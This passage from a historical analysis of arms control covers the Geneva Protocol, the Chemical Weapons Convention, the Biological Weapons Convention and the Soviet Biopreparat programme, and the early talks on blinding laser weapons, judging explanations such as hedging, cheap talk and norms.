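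The talks on autonomous weapons don't fit the hedging explanation very well. A government worried mainly about a rival's compliance should keep asking how to check it. Altmann finds it striking that verification has not been prominent in the debate, unlike in earlier arms control. Perhaps governments see no point in discussing inspections before they agree on a rule, or assume that inspections are impossible. An American national commission described arms control for AI-enabled weapons as "currently technically unverifiable". But Altmann also warns that governments have sometimes cited unverifiability as a pretext to avoid opposing arms control openly. A workable verification proposal like Altmann's would show whether a government that raised this objection was sincere.

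### How one state's hedge provokes another's

The main objection to hedging is that a rival can't tell it apart from preparing to cheat, since both involve building the weapon and keeping the details secret. The rival's own precautions then seem to confirm the first state's fears. Soviet leaders suspected the United States of keeping a secret biological weapons programme after it had renounced such weapons. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* describes a similar problem with autonomous weapons, where countries that develop them defensively still advance the technology and add to the arms race.

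The illustration treated p, the chance that the rival would use the weapon, as fixed, but a state's own programme may change it. Suppose p is 0.2 if the state builds the weapon and only 0.05 if it doesn't, because the rival would feel less threatened. The state's expected loss is then 2.0 if it builds and 1.0 if it doesn't, so it should not build. But a state that has already built the weapon sees only the 0.2 risk. If it assumes that the risk would stay the same after it disarmed, it will expect a loss of 4.0 from disarming and keep the weapon.

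Deterrence can have the opposite effect. If the rival would use the weapon with a chance of 0.3 against an unarmed state and 0.1 against an armed one, the expected loss is 1.5 units with building and 6.0 without. Governments rarely know which of these situations they are in, and defence ministries have reasons to assume the second. Building unnecessarily is also the less harmful mistake, since it loses a state 1 unit in the first example, while disarming wrongly loses it 4.5 in the second.

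A hedging state can try to look less threatening by keeping its weapons in storage, publishing their numbers or inviting observers to its exercises. These measures work best for weapons that other governments can count. Even if a government let its rival count every drone it owned, the rival wouldn't know how many could attack without an operator.

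## Chemical weapons: from a ban on use in 1925 to a ban on possession in 1993

In 1925 governments agreed not to use poison gas in war, but some of them were still making it in the 1980s. No other ban on using a weapon has lasted so long while states kept producing it, so this is the best available case for studying why states accept such bans and whether the bans restrain them.

### How an export ban became a ban on use

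The conference that produced the Geneva Protocol met in May 1925 to regulate the arms trade. Zanders (2025) recounts in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* that the American delegation proposed a ban on exporting gas meant for war. Countries without a chemical industry objected that they would have no gas while neighbours with one could make as much as they liked. Delegates also had no good way to tell gas for war from the same substances sold to industry. They concluded that a trade ban would achieve little unless using gas was banned altogether. But the conference had no mandate to negotiate disarmament, so it banned use but not production.

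Many officials involved did not think such a ban would change much. The great powers had agreed on a similar ban in Washington in 1922, and Price and Tannenwald report that delegates accepted it because they thought it repeated older promises and would not prevent anyone from preparing for gas warfare. One of those promises was made in 1899, when governments banned shells filled with asphyxiating gas before anyone had developed one. The Washington treaty never took effect because France objected to its rules on submarines, but the drafters of the 1925 ban reused its wording.

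These governments gave up very little, as the cheap-talk explanation predicts. But each ban made the next one easier to pass, because supporters could present the new ban as a restatement of existing law. Price and Tannenwald doubt that the bans of the 1920s would have succeeded without the one from 1899.

### A promise not to strike first

The parties to the protocol made their promise to one another. Zanders compares this to a contract, which no longer applies once one side breaks it. Many governments spelled this out in reservations, which are conditions that a state attaches when it joins a treaty. France did so in 1926, the Soviet Union in 1928 and Britain in 1930, and Canada, Australia, India and Iraq were among the others. Their reservations typically had two parts:

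- the protocol applied only towards states that had also joined it;
- it stopped applying towards an enemy if that enemy or one of its allies used gas.

NTI's *Geneva Protocol* explains that states' reservations and the protocol's contractual form made it a no-first-use agreement. Italy and Germany joined without reservations but could still argue that the contract released them if an enemy used gas first.

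The reservations gave governments a lawful reason to build chemical weapons, because a state without them could not use its right to retaliate in kind. By rough estimates, the United States produced 135,000 tons of chemical agents during the Second World War, Germany 70,000 and Britain 40,000. Britain gave up its chemical weapons in the late 1950s, but the United States and the Soviet Union kept producing them. When the United States and Russia declared their stocks to international inspectors in the late 1990s, the United States had about 28,000 tonnes left and Russia about 40,000.

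Countries may have built some of these weapons more out of habit than strategy. In a 1969 report, *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents*, the American government admitted that it had maintained a chemical warfare programme since the First World War without a fully developed policy on what it was for.

### Where states broke the ban

Three states used gas on a large scale between 1935 and 1988.

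| Case | Had the user joined? | Had the victim joined? | Could the victim reply with gas? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy in Ethiopia, 1935–36 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Japan in China, 1937–45 | No; it signed in 1925 but ratified only in 1970 | Yes | Hardly |
| Iraq against Iran, 1983–88 | Yes, with reservations | Yes | Hardly |

Iraq also gassed its own Kurdish citizens, killing thousands in the town of Halabja in March 1988. The protocol covers war between parties, so it did not clearly apply to a government's attack on its own people.

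Deterrence theory would predict this pattern, since none of the victims could retaliate effectively. Price and Tannenwald suggest that it also arose because governments saw the ban as a rule for wars among "civilized" nations. Italy argued that Ethiopia was not "worthy of the rank of a civilized nation". Foreign reaction was also weak. The League of Nations imposed sanctions on Italy but left out oil, and half a century later the Security Council did little about Iraq even after UN investigators confirmed that it was using gas. Duck of Minerva's *taboo or not taboo* (2013) describes the mild response to Iraq as consistent with a long habit of quietly tolerating gas attacks outside the industrialised world.

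States changed how they justified using gas. In the First World War, Germany argued that gas was no crueller than artillery. Iraq denied using it until the last year of its war with Iran, then said it supported the general rule against gas but had a right to defend its territory. Iraq would have had little reason to deny or excuse its use of gas if it had felt no pressure from that rule.

### Why gas stayed off the battlefields of Europe

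Both sides in Europe entered the Second World War expecting gas attacks. Germany murdered civilians with gas in its death camps, but neither side adopted gas as a weapon against the other's armies or cities. Historians usually explain this restraint by some combination of fear of retaliation, lack of military preparation, and moral and legal opposition.

The Allies made the threat of retaliation explicit. President Franklin Roosevelt said in June 1943 that the United States would not use gas "unless they are first used by our enemies". *Holding Their Breath* (2024), EuropeNow's review of a book by the historian Marion Girard Dorsey, notes that Allied use always depended on the enemy using gas first, and that the Axis states knew the Allies had gas. German officials also wrongly suspected that the Allies had matched Germany's newest agents.

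According to Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, Germany also had practical problems: many of its latest agents were not ready when the war began, and raw materials were increasingly scarce. Early victories with conventional weapons also made gas seem less necessary.

But fear of retaliation doesn't easily explain how the two sides handled accidents. Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, describes several incidents that either side could have used as a pretext for gas warfare:

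- In 1939 Polish troops defending a bridge used mustard gas and killed several Germans. The German army assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered it, and a general stopped the foreign ministry from using the incident as propaganda.
- In 1941 German commanders received five reports of Soviet gas attacks. Twelve soldiers had mustard gas wounds, but the commanders decided that the evidence was too weak to act on.
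- In December 1943 German bombers hit an American ship in the Italian port of Bari. It was carrying gas bombs in case the Allies needed to retaliate, and the gas killed sailors and townspeople. The Allies tried to keep the cause secret.

Legro attributes this restraint to military culture, meaning an armed force's beliefs about how it should fight. British officers disliked gas because it had complicated the battlefield in the First World War and brought civilian chemists into military affairs. German officers wanted fast-moving offensives, which gas slowed down. The two countries reacted very differently to accidents involving weapons they liked. When German bombers hit London by mistake in August 1940, Britain, whose air force believed in strategic bombing, attacked Berlin.

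A government that feared retaliation would also have wanted to hush up such incidents. Legro's best evidence against that explanation comes from India. In 1942 the British army chose to ignore reports that Japan was using gas in China, because India was vulnerable to a gas attack. By 1944 India was no longer at risk, but the chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence of Japanese gas use.

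In July 1944, with German flying bombs falling on London, Churchill asked the chiefs of staff to study using gas against Germany and told them to leave morality out of it. They advised against using gas. The air force did not want to carry it in place of explosives and incendiaries, which it considered proven. Churchill was unconvinced but complained that he could not fight "the parsons and the warriors" at the same time.

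If Price and Tannenwald are right about how taboos work, militaries were reluctant to use gas partly because its moral opponents had succeeded in stigmatizing it. This is plausible for Britain and the United States but less convincing for Germany, where the army's preference for rapid movement seems enough to explain its reluctance. *Collections* (2020), an essay on the military history blog ACOUP, similarly argues that modern armies in general gave up gas because it did not suit the way they fight.

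The Pacific war is the strongest evidence for the taboo. The United States did not use gas there, even though it would have been effective against Japanese soldiers in caves and tunnels, Japan had already used it in China, and by 1945 Japan had little ability to retaliate against American forces. But the taboo had limits. *Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* analyses a 1944 survey of American enlisted men in Hawaii, in which up to 91% supported using gas against Japan. Only 24% wanted to use it first. The other 67% supported it only in retaliation, which was close to the position governments had written into their reservations.

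Deterrence probably mattered most in the last year of the war in Europe, when Germany was desperate and Allied bombers could reach all its cities. It explains much less about the Pacific war. The military's dislike of gas explains the handling of accidents better than the other two accounts do, but it doesn't explain why gas had a special status, since armies dislike many weapons without treating a single use as a crisis.

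### Why the United States took fifty years to ratify

The United States had proposed the ban on gas, and in 1922 its Senate had approved the Washington treaty without a dissenting vote. Yet the United States did not ratify the Geneva Protocol until 1975. *Geneva Protocol*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, records that the Senate's foreign relations committee backed the protocol in 1926, but strong lobbying followed and the full Senate did not vote on it. The army's Chemical Warfare Service, the chemists' professional society and veterans' groups opposed it. The American Legion, the largest veterans' organisation, called gas "one of the most humane weapons of warfare", according to *U.S. Ratification Failure*. President Harry Truman withdrew the protocol from the Senate in 1947.

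During the Vietnam War, American forces used tear gas against enemy troops and herbicides to strip the leaves from forests. In 1966 Hungary charged at the United Nations that this violated the 1925 Geneva Protocol. The United States replied that the protocol covered neither. In December 1969 the General Assembly voted by 80 to 3, with 36 abstentions, that international law forbade the use of all chemical agents in war. The United States, Australia and Portugal voted against.

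After reviewing American policy on chemical and biological weapons, President Richard Nixon sent the protocol back to the Senate in 1970. He asked for the right to retaliate with chemical weapons and maintained that tear gas and herbicides were exempt. The committee would not accept the exemption and postponed its decision. The State Department's *The Geneva Protocol* (1971), a memorandum to Nixon, urged him to win the Senate's consent by immediately ending the use of herbicides in Vietnam.

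The government was divided much as Putnam's two-level game would suggest. In *Geneva Protocol*, a memorandum to President Gerald Ford, national security adviser Henry Kissinger reported that the Pentagon wanted to keep the option of using tear gas and herbicides first, while the State Department and the arms control agency were willing to give up most of it. He pointed out that only 4 of the protocol's 98 parties agreed with the American interpretation and 52 had expressly disagreed. He recommended a compromise in which Ford would renounce most first use of both agents as a matter of national policy, without conceding that the protocol required it.

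Senators asked what would stop a later president from reversing this policy. Fred Iklé, who ran the arms control agency, said there would be no formal legal obstacle, but a reversal could have "extremely grave political repercussions" because the Senate's consent depended on the policy. Ford was tying later presidents' hands in the way Fearon described. The Senate approved the protocol unanimously in December 1974, and Ford signed the ratification the following month.

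The dispute is good evidence for norm entrepreneurship. The United States accepted limits on two weapons its armed forces considered useful, and the pressure came from senators and foreign governments rather than from a rival's weapons. However, the limits did not affect its stockpile of lethal gas or its right to use that gas in retaliation.

### How inspections made a full ban possible

American and Soviet negotiators discussed a ban on possession in the late 1970s but could not agree on how to verify it. In 1984 Vice-President George Bush presented a draft treaty that would have let inspectors visit suspicious sites at short notice, without giving the inspected state a right to refuse. Many observers thought the United States proposed this expecting the Soviet Union to reject it.

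In April 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union had stopped making chemical weapons. His foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted the principle of mandatory inspections in August, and in October the Soviet Union showed foreign diplomats some of its chemical weapons at a military site. The United States nevertheless resumed production in December, after a pause of eighteen years. A government that was only hedging should cut back when its rival does, but nobody had yet verified that the Soviet Union had stopped production. American officials also argued that new weapons would give Moscow a reason to keep negotiating.

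After a trial exchange of data and visits, President Bush and Gorbachev signed an agreement in June 1990 to destroy chemical weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union promised to stop production and cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each, under inspection. The agreement never entered into force, but it showed other governments that the two largest possessors were willing to disarm.

The United States still wanted to keep 2% of its stockpile until every state capable of making chemical weapons had joined the new treaty, and to keep its right to retaliate. Other governments objected to a treaty that gave a few members special rights. In May 1991 Bush dropped both demands, promising that once the treaty was in force the United States would not use chemical weapons for any reason, including retaliation. A few months earlier, an American-led coalition had defeated Iraq, which had chemical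 weapons, without using any itself. That made it easier to believe the United States could punish a chemical attack by other means.

Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and it took effect in 1997. Its parties promise "never under any circumstances" to use chemical weapons, so one party's violation no longer releases the others from the ban. The convention allows no reservations to its articles. Parties must declare their weapons and relevant factories to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors check the declarations and watch the weapons being destroyed.

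Any party can also request a challenge inspection of any site in another party's territory. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority within twelve hours. The inspected state can cover sensitive equipment and negotiate which rooms the inspectors enter, but it must make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying. This arrangement, called managed access, lets a state answer an accusation without revealing all its secrets, which deals with the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe. The United States had come to want such protection for its own military sites. When Congress put the convention into American law in 1998, it also let the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. No party requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first twenty-five years, so nobody knows how well the system would work against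 a state determined to hide something.

### Destruction and later violations

The states that declared chemical weapons destroyed just over 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. Russia and the United States, which held the two large stockpiles, missed the original deadline of 2007 and its extension to 2012. Russia finished in 2017, and the United States destroyed its last declared weapon in Kentucky in July 2023, after spending tens of billions of dollars. Spending that much to destroy gas under inspection is a costly signal that a state does not plan to use it.

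But inspectors can confirm the destruction of only those weapons that a state declares. Syria joined the convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a nerve gas attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. OPCW investigators later found that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017, and in 2021 the parties suspended Syria's voting rights. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities invited inspectors in. By 2025 the OPCW suspected there were more than a hundred sites to examine, while Assad had declared fewer than thirty.

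Russia's record is also poor. In 1992 Vil Mirzayanov, one of the scientists involved, disclosed that the Soviet Union had secretly developed a new family of nerve agents while it negotiated the ban. Britain accused Russia of using one of these agents in an attempted assassination in Salisbury in 2018, and Russia denied it.

The convention settled the old dispute over tear gas by allowing police to use it but banning it as a method of warfare, and tear gas is now at issue again in Ukraine. In July 2025 Dutch and German intelligence agencies reported that Russian use of chemical agents had become widespread. Ukraine then investigated a grenade that a drone had dropped into a trench in September 2024. Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that OPCW-approved laboratories confirmed tear gas in samples from the scene. Ukraine itself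 attributed the attack to Russian forces, partly on the basis of a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel. Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026) describes the investigation as the first to link the gas to Russia's military. *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Russia's envoy dismissed the evidence as a fabricated post.

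Ukraine has counted more than 14,000 such incidents since 2022. In November 2026, 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop. Like Iraq in the 1980s, Russia denies the use rather than defending it.

### Why the second treaty took 68 years

Cheap talk explains why states signed the protocol better than it explains what they did afterwards. Governments that thought the promise unimportant could sign easily, and the reservations protected those that took it more seriously. From then until the 1980s the main producers largely hedged. They kept gas in case an enemy used it, and Britain, Germany and the United States did not use it in battle even during the Second World War. The move to a full ban also fits hedging, since the superpowers agreed to disarm only after they had accepted inspections. Campaigners and other governments had more influence on the American ratification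 in 1975 and on the talks that followed the gas attack on Halabja. In January 1989, after that attack, 149 states met in Paris to condemn chemical weapons.

Dual use does not explain most of the delay between the two bans. According to Zanders, the solution of defining a chemical weapon by its purpose rather than its ingredients came from technical committees of the League of Nations. A British draft treaty of 1933 would have banned preparations for chemical warfare, but the disarmament conference considering it collapsed after Hitler withdrew Germany.

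After 1945 the main obstacle to a ban on possession was inspection. The Soviet Union would not let foreigners into its military sites, and the United States would not give up its chemical weapons on a Soviet promise alone. The right to retaliate made the delay tolerable, because each side could keep a stockpile without breaking the protocol and justify it as keeping the peace.

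## Biological weapons: a full ban that one signatory broke in secret

Governments agreed to give up biological weapons in 1972, two decades before chemical ones. They agreed so early partly because the United States had already decided to destroy its biological weapons, and partly because the treaty required no inspections. The Soviet Union helped write the treaty and signed it, then built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

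### The American review of 1969

In April 1969 Melvin Laird, President Nixon's new defense secretary, asked for a review of the country's chemical and biological weapons. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, says he did so because he expected criticism. The Army had accidentally killed about 3,000 sheep in a nerve gas test in Utah the year before, and American forces were using herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam.

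The U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide to the declassified papers, shows that the review went slowly. The Pentagon was late with its contribution, so Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, had to extend the deadline to October. The American ambassador to the United Nations warned that his delegation would struggle if it still had no policy to defend.

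Pentagon officials disagreed about biological weapons. In their 2009 study *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*, Jonathan Tucker and Erin Mahan describe rival papers from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who wanted to keep the weapons, and from civilian analysts, who doubted their usefulness. A panel of the president's science advisers also found that the weapons had little military value. The Army ran the programme but was largely excluded from the review.

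Supporters of biological weapons argued that the weapons might deter a biological attack, and that the United States should keep some capability "as a hedge" in case an enemy made a breakthrough. But a hedge is worth having only if a state would be badly exposed without it, and the United States already had nuclear weapons. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire remembered the president saying, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em."

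On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited the programme to defensive research, but he kept lethal chemical weapons for retaliation. The U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which records his orders, told officials to stop using the term "chemical and biological warfare" and to refer separately to a "Chemical Warfare Program" and a "Biological Research Program". In February 1970 he extended the renunciation to toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

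Nixon said he renounced biological weapons because they were unpredictable and might be uncontrollable. In *Biological warfare*, a 2000 book review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Tucker rejected this explanation because the Army's own trials had contradicted it. He found it more plausible that officials wanted to convince poorer countries that the weapons were not worth having, since they could have given those countries a cheap way to counter the American nuclear arsenal. Nixon may also have hoped to deflect criticism of the Vietnam War while protecting the chemical weapons that the Pentagon valued more.

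Whatever his motives, Nixon cancelled a working programme and destroyed its stockpile when no treaty required him to. A government that was only pretending to oppose the weapons would probably not have done this. But if the civilian analysts were right that the weapons were worth little, he gave up little, and his decision was a weaker signal to Moscow.

### How negotiators separated germs from gas

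Britain had proposed in 1968 that governments deal with biological weapons before chemical ones. Armies had used gas on a large scale and many still wanted it, while biological weapons were mostly untried and seemed less useful, so a ban on them looked easier to get. Nixon backed the British draft treaty. The Soviet Union and its allies insisted on a single treaty covering both kinds of weapon, and many non-aligned countries also preferred this. One reason to prefer a single treaty was that governments might lose interest in banning chemical weapons once they had banned the less useful kind.

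On 30 March 1971 the Soviet Union dropped this demand and presented its own draft on biological weapons alone. The Press' *Germ warfare pact nearer* (1971) described this as a sudden change after two years of Soviet criticism of the British approach. The Communist Party's congress opened in Moscow that same day, and CBW Events' *March 2021 selections* (2021), part of a chronology of chemical and biological arms control, quotes a press report that the Soviet government had clearly timed the announcement to coincide with it. *Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff*, sent to Kissinger that day, instead links the change to a Soviet expectation that the United States would soon ratify the 1925 Geneva Protocol, though ratification took nearly four more years.

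The negotiators also had to decide whether the new treaty should ban use. Alva Myrdal, the Swedish representative, argued that it should not, because the Geneva Protocol already banned use and rules on use belonged to the laws of war. Her view prevailed, which is why the convention's first article doesn't mention use.

In August 1971 the American and Soviet delegations submitted identical drafts. Leitenberg (2014) points out in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the two delegations had removed two important provisions of the British text, on-site verification and a ban on research. The General Assembly approved the treaty on 16 December by 110 votes to none, with one abstention. Governments began signing it in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

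### What counts as defence

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective, disease-preventing or other peaceful purposes. It does not list forbidden organisms. Tuzmukhamedov (2021), in an introduction to the convention for the United Nations' legal website, calls the rule a test of type, quantity and purpose.

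A laboratory developing a vaccine may therefore keep a small sample of a dangerous organism, but a government would have trouble justifying far more than its vaccine researchers could ever use. The test is much less helpful at the research stage. A weapons scientist may then need no more material than a vaccine scientist and may work in the same kind of building, so an outsider would have to judge what the work was for.

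Defensive research is the hardest to judge, because scientists can't design protection against a weapon without some idea of what it could do. Nixon's decision memorandum allowed research into the offensive aspects of biological agents where defence required it. A paper filed with a letter from Bennett, who chaired the science advisers' panel, raises the question of whether the United States should do even its defensive work in secret. Secrecy keeps an enemy from learning where a country's defences are weak, but it makes it harder to believe the work is defensive.

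The United States faced this problem in September 2001, when The New York Times reported that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet biological bomb to study the threat. American officials considered the project defensive and therefore lawful. Some arms control experts disagreed, because the convention's exception for protective purposes covers agents and toxins but not devices for delivering them.

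A state that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, which may then investigate. As a permanent member of the council, the Soviet Union could veto any action against itself. Other treaties of the period had stronger arrangements. Tuzmukhamedov contrasts the convention with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which relied on the International Atomic Energy Agency to check compliance.

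The Soviet Union did not want foreign inspectors on its territory, and Western governments doubted that inspectors could tell a weapons laboratory from a medical one. The United States could accept a treaty without inspections more easily for biological weapons than for gas, because it had already decided that it did not need biological weapons even if others had them.

### The programme behind Biopreparat

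The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928, but by the late 1960s the programme was making so little progress that, according to one of its scientists, military commanders considered closing it. At the end of 1971, within weeks of the General Assembly's vote, the Communist Party's Central Committee instead approved what Leitenberg calls a massive expansion.

*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes a top-secret 1971 edict that gave modern biotechnology high military priority and ordered the creation of Biopreparat. This organisation appeared to belong to the civilian biotechnology industry but reported to a directorate of the military's General Staff. The defence, agriculture and health ministries ran other parts of the programme. Together they had 40 to 50 facilities, including at least seven factories that could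 begin mass production if the leadership expected a major war. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that the programme employed tens of thousands of people at its peak.

The best early evidence of a violation came from an accident. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. The United States asked for an explanation, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials had no right to inspect the plant, so they could not prove otherwise, and no country took a complaint to the Security Council.

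The programme stayed secret for another decade, until Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the Biopreparat institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. The American and British governments asked Moscow in March 1990 to end the programme. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen further approaches by their leaders, ministers and ambassadors over the next year or so. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. His military officials were also lying to him about it, and he was losing control of the country.

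In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted under American pressure that the programme had existed and promised to abolish it. That September, Russia agreed to give the United States and Britain access to its military biological facilities. Talks on arranging the visits collapsed in 1996, and outsiders have never inspected the three main military laboratories. After Vladimir Putin came to power, Russia withdrew Yeltsin's admission and claimed all the Soviet work had been defensive. The convention's exception for defensive work makes that claim possible, and outsiders could properly test it only with access to the laboratories and their records.

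### Why Soviet leaders broke the treaty

The Politburo's discussions of the decision are still secret. Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote the standard history of the programme in 2012. According to CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, they relied on interviews with Soviet scientists, Central Committee papers, and declassified American and British documents. But the Central Committee papers date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision, and the scientists' security clearances were too low for them to know why the leadership had made that decision.

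Soviet leaders may have broken the ban because they believed the Americans were cheating. Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed scientists about their work in secret laboratories, and all of them had heard in KGB briefings that the United States still had an offensive programme and that the Soviet Union therefore needed one. The briefings don't show that the leadership believed this. Zilinskas thinks the heads of the intelligence services must have known that the American programme had ended, though they may not have told everyone who made decisions. Leitenberg adds that Soviet intelligence never found the supposed American programme.

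American deception may have encouraged the suspicion. From 1965 the FBI and the Army fed the Soviet Union false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to send messages that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

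The operation is well documented, but its effect is not. In their 2012 book, Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote that it "may have led to" a large expansion of the Soviet work on anthrax. Two years later, Leitenberg concluded from his interviews with former officials and senior scientists that it had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the convention. Both could be true, because the deception could have expanded the anthrax work without influencing that decision.

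There is more evidence for institutional interests. Soviet biology had fallen far behind in the decades when Stalin and Khrushchev backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious chemist with access to the party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wanted money to catch up. Nearly all former weapons scientists named him as the new programme's most influential advocate. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would never pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas concedes that the quotation may be apocryphal. Pasechnik also described a memorandum in which Ovchinnikov made the military case, but he had only heard about it from friends.

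Ovchinnikov found an ally in General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme and had to defend it against officers who thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. Zilinskas infers that Smirnov used the supposed American threat to persuade them. An American military journal had published an article about engineered biological weapons in 1970. In the Soviet Union such an article would have meant official approval, so Soviet officers may have assumed that this one had official approval too.

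The low risk of detection is also an inference, though a strong one. Zilinskas lists good prospects for secrecy among six factors behind the decision, and the treaty's lack of inspections certainly improved them. But secrecy explains only why Soviet leaders thought they could get away with the programme, not why they wanted it. The weapons also could not deter rivals who didn't know about them. If the leaders had wanted them mainly as a deterrent, they would have had to let their enemies suspect something.

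Hedging therefore explains this case poorly. The timing also counts against it, because the Soviet Union expanded its programme after the Americans had begun destroying theirs. Brezhnev reportedly told the Politburo in 1971 that improved relations with the West were temporary and that the Soviet Union would continue its "massive military programs" to gain the upper hand. If the quotation is accurate, it suggests that the Soviet Union was seeking superiority.

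Hedging could still explain the decision if the leaders sincerely disbelieved the Americans or were worried about another rival. Many of the scientists thought the main target was China, which had fought the Soviet Union on their border in 1969 and did not join the convention until 1984. The United States could not have removed that concern by giving up its own weapons.

The Soviet signature looks more like cheap talk, because the leaders gained diplomatic credit from it and could expect to break the treaty without getting caught. Many of the diplomats who negotiated the treaty may still have believed what they said in Geneva, because the programme was even more secret than the nuclear one and very few civilian officials had clearance to know about it.

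### The attempt to add inspections

Yeltsin's admission gave new urgency to the verification work that the convention's parties had started in 1991. They began negotiating a protocol in 1995, and by 2001 they had a draft that would have required states to declare certain facilities and accept visits and investigations.

In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft verification protocol. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would put American biodefence and companies' trade secrets at risk without catching cheats. Supporters replied that even imperfect inspections would make cheating harder and more expensive. That December the United States also tried to end the negotiating group's mandate, and the parties suspended their review conference for a year. They have not negotiated a verification protocol since.

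In 2001 the United States refused to let inspectors into its laboratories, even though it had no offensive programme to hide. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security explains this fairly well. A refusal of inspections is therefore not proof of cheating, although the Soviet Union was cheating when it refused them thirty years earlier.

The parties returned to compliance and verification as one of seven topics in a working group that is due to report to a review conference in 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that the August 2026 session made progress on a body to follow developments in science and technology. But with only five days of negotiation left, delegates still disagreed about transfers. Some wanted easier access to biological materials and equipment for peaceful purposes, while others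 wanted to keep their right to refuse exports.

The group met again in Geneva that December. According to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026), António Guterres reminded the delegates that the convention still had no way to verify compliance, and warned that advances in AI and biotechnology were making the means to develop biological weapons easier to obtain. In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, Khotcholava (2026) argues that any new measures must cover threats to agriculture and materiel as well as AI-enabled ones. A broader agreement would offer more protection but give governments more to disagree about.

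### A stricter ban with less effect

The 1972 convention forbade much more than the Geneva Protocol, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from building biological weapons. The protocol's ban on using gas, by contrast, held between the main enemies in Europe during the Second World War. There is no good evidence that Soviet forces ever used biological weapons in war, but the Soviet Union had already promised not to when it joined the protocol in 1928.

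The protocol was helped by fear of retaliation and because an army can't easily hide a gas attack. The convention had neither advantage, since the United States had given up retaliation in kind and the forbidden work took place in closed laboratories. A treaty that bans both building and use without providing for inspections may therefore restrain only use.

The convention may still have restrained other countries more effectively. Tucker argues that many more states would probably have sought biological weapons if the United States had not discredited them by giving up its own. Nobody can test this directly, but it is plausible because most governments had no large programme to protect and could see a superpower doing without one.

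The American commitment to disarm was sincere, but it did little to reassure Moscow. The United States destroyed its weapons in front of journalists, and in August 1972 it showed a Soviet delegation around former weapons buildings that it was turning into cancer laboratories. Boris Petrovsky, the health minister who led the delegation, complained that the visit was superficial. His complaint was reasonable, because a tour of a few disused buildings could not rule out that the work had moved elsewhere.

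A longer tour in December 1991 seems to have been more convincing. Ken Alibek, then a senior Biopreparat official, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* that he had expected to find an American weapons programme and found none. His superiors still wanted a report that there was one. He left for the United States the following year and told its government what he knew.

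## Blinding lasers: a ban on use and transfer that left production legal

The 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons banned the use and transfer of these weapons but left their production legal. Even so, the United States cancelled its most advanced blinding laser about a week before states adopted the protocol, and a Chinese company seems to have stopped selling a similar one. By contrast, the Soviet Union secretly built biological weapons even though the Biological Weapons Convention prohibited it. China later named the blinding laser protocol as its model for a rule on autonomous weapons.

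### Years of indifference

Armies began using lasers in the 1960s to measure the distance to a target, and later to guide bombs and missiles. The beam can permanently damage the eyes of anyone who looks into it. In the mid-1970s, American companies began developing lasers as weapons. Sweden had already proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1973, according to Arkin's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (1995), but few governments supported it.

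In 1986 Sweden tried again, this time with Switzerland, at an international conference of the Red Cross, which governments attend. Their draft resolution would have declared that using lasers against people was illegal because it caused unnecessary suffering. Doswald-Beck, a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) who took part in the later negotiations, recalls that a few states interested in the weapons opposed the draft and that most of the others thought such weapons were science fiction. The conference only asked governments to take care when developing new weapons.

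The ICRC then held four meetings of experts:

- In June 1989 they discussed whether anyone was likely to make the weapons on a large scale and whether existing law already forbade their use.
- In the spring of 1990 specialists studied how lasers damage the eye.
- That November doctors and psychiatrists compared blindness with other war injuries, because opponents of a ban argued that it was better to blind a soldier than to kill him.
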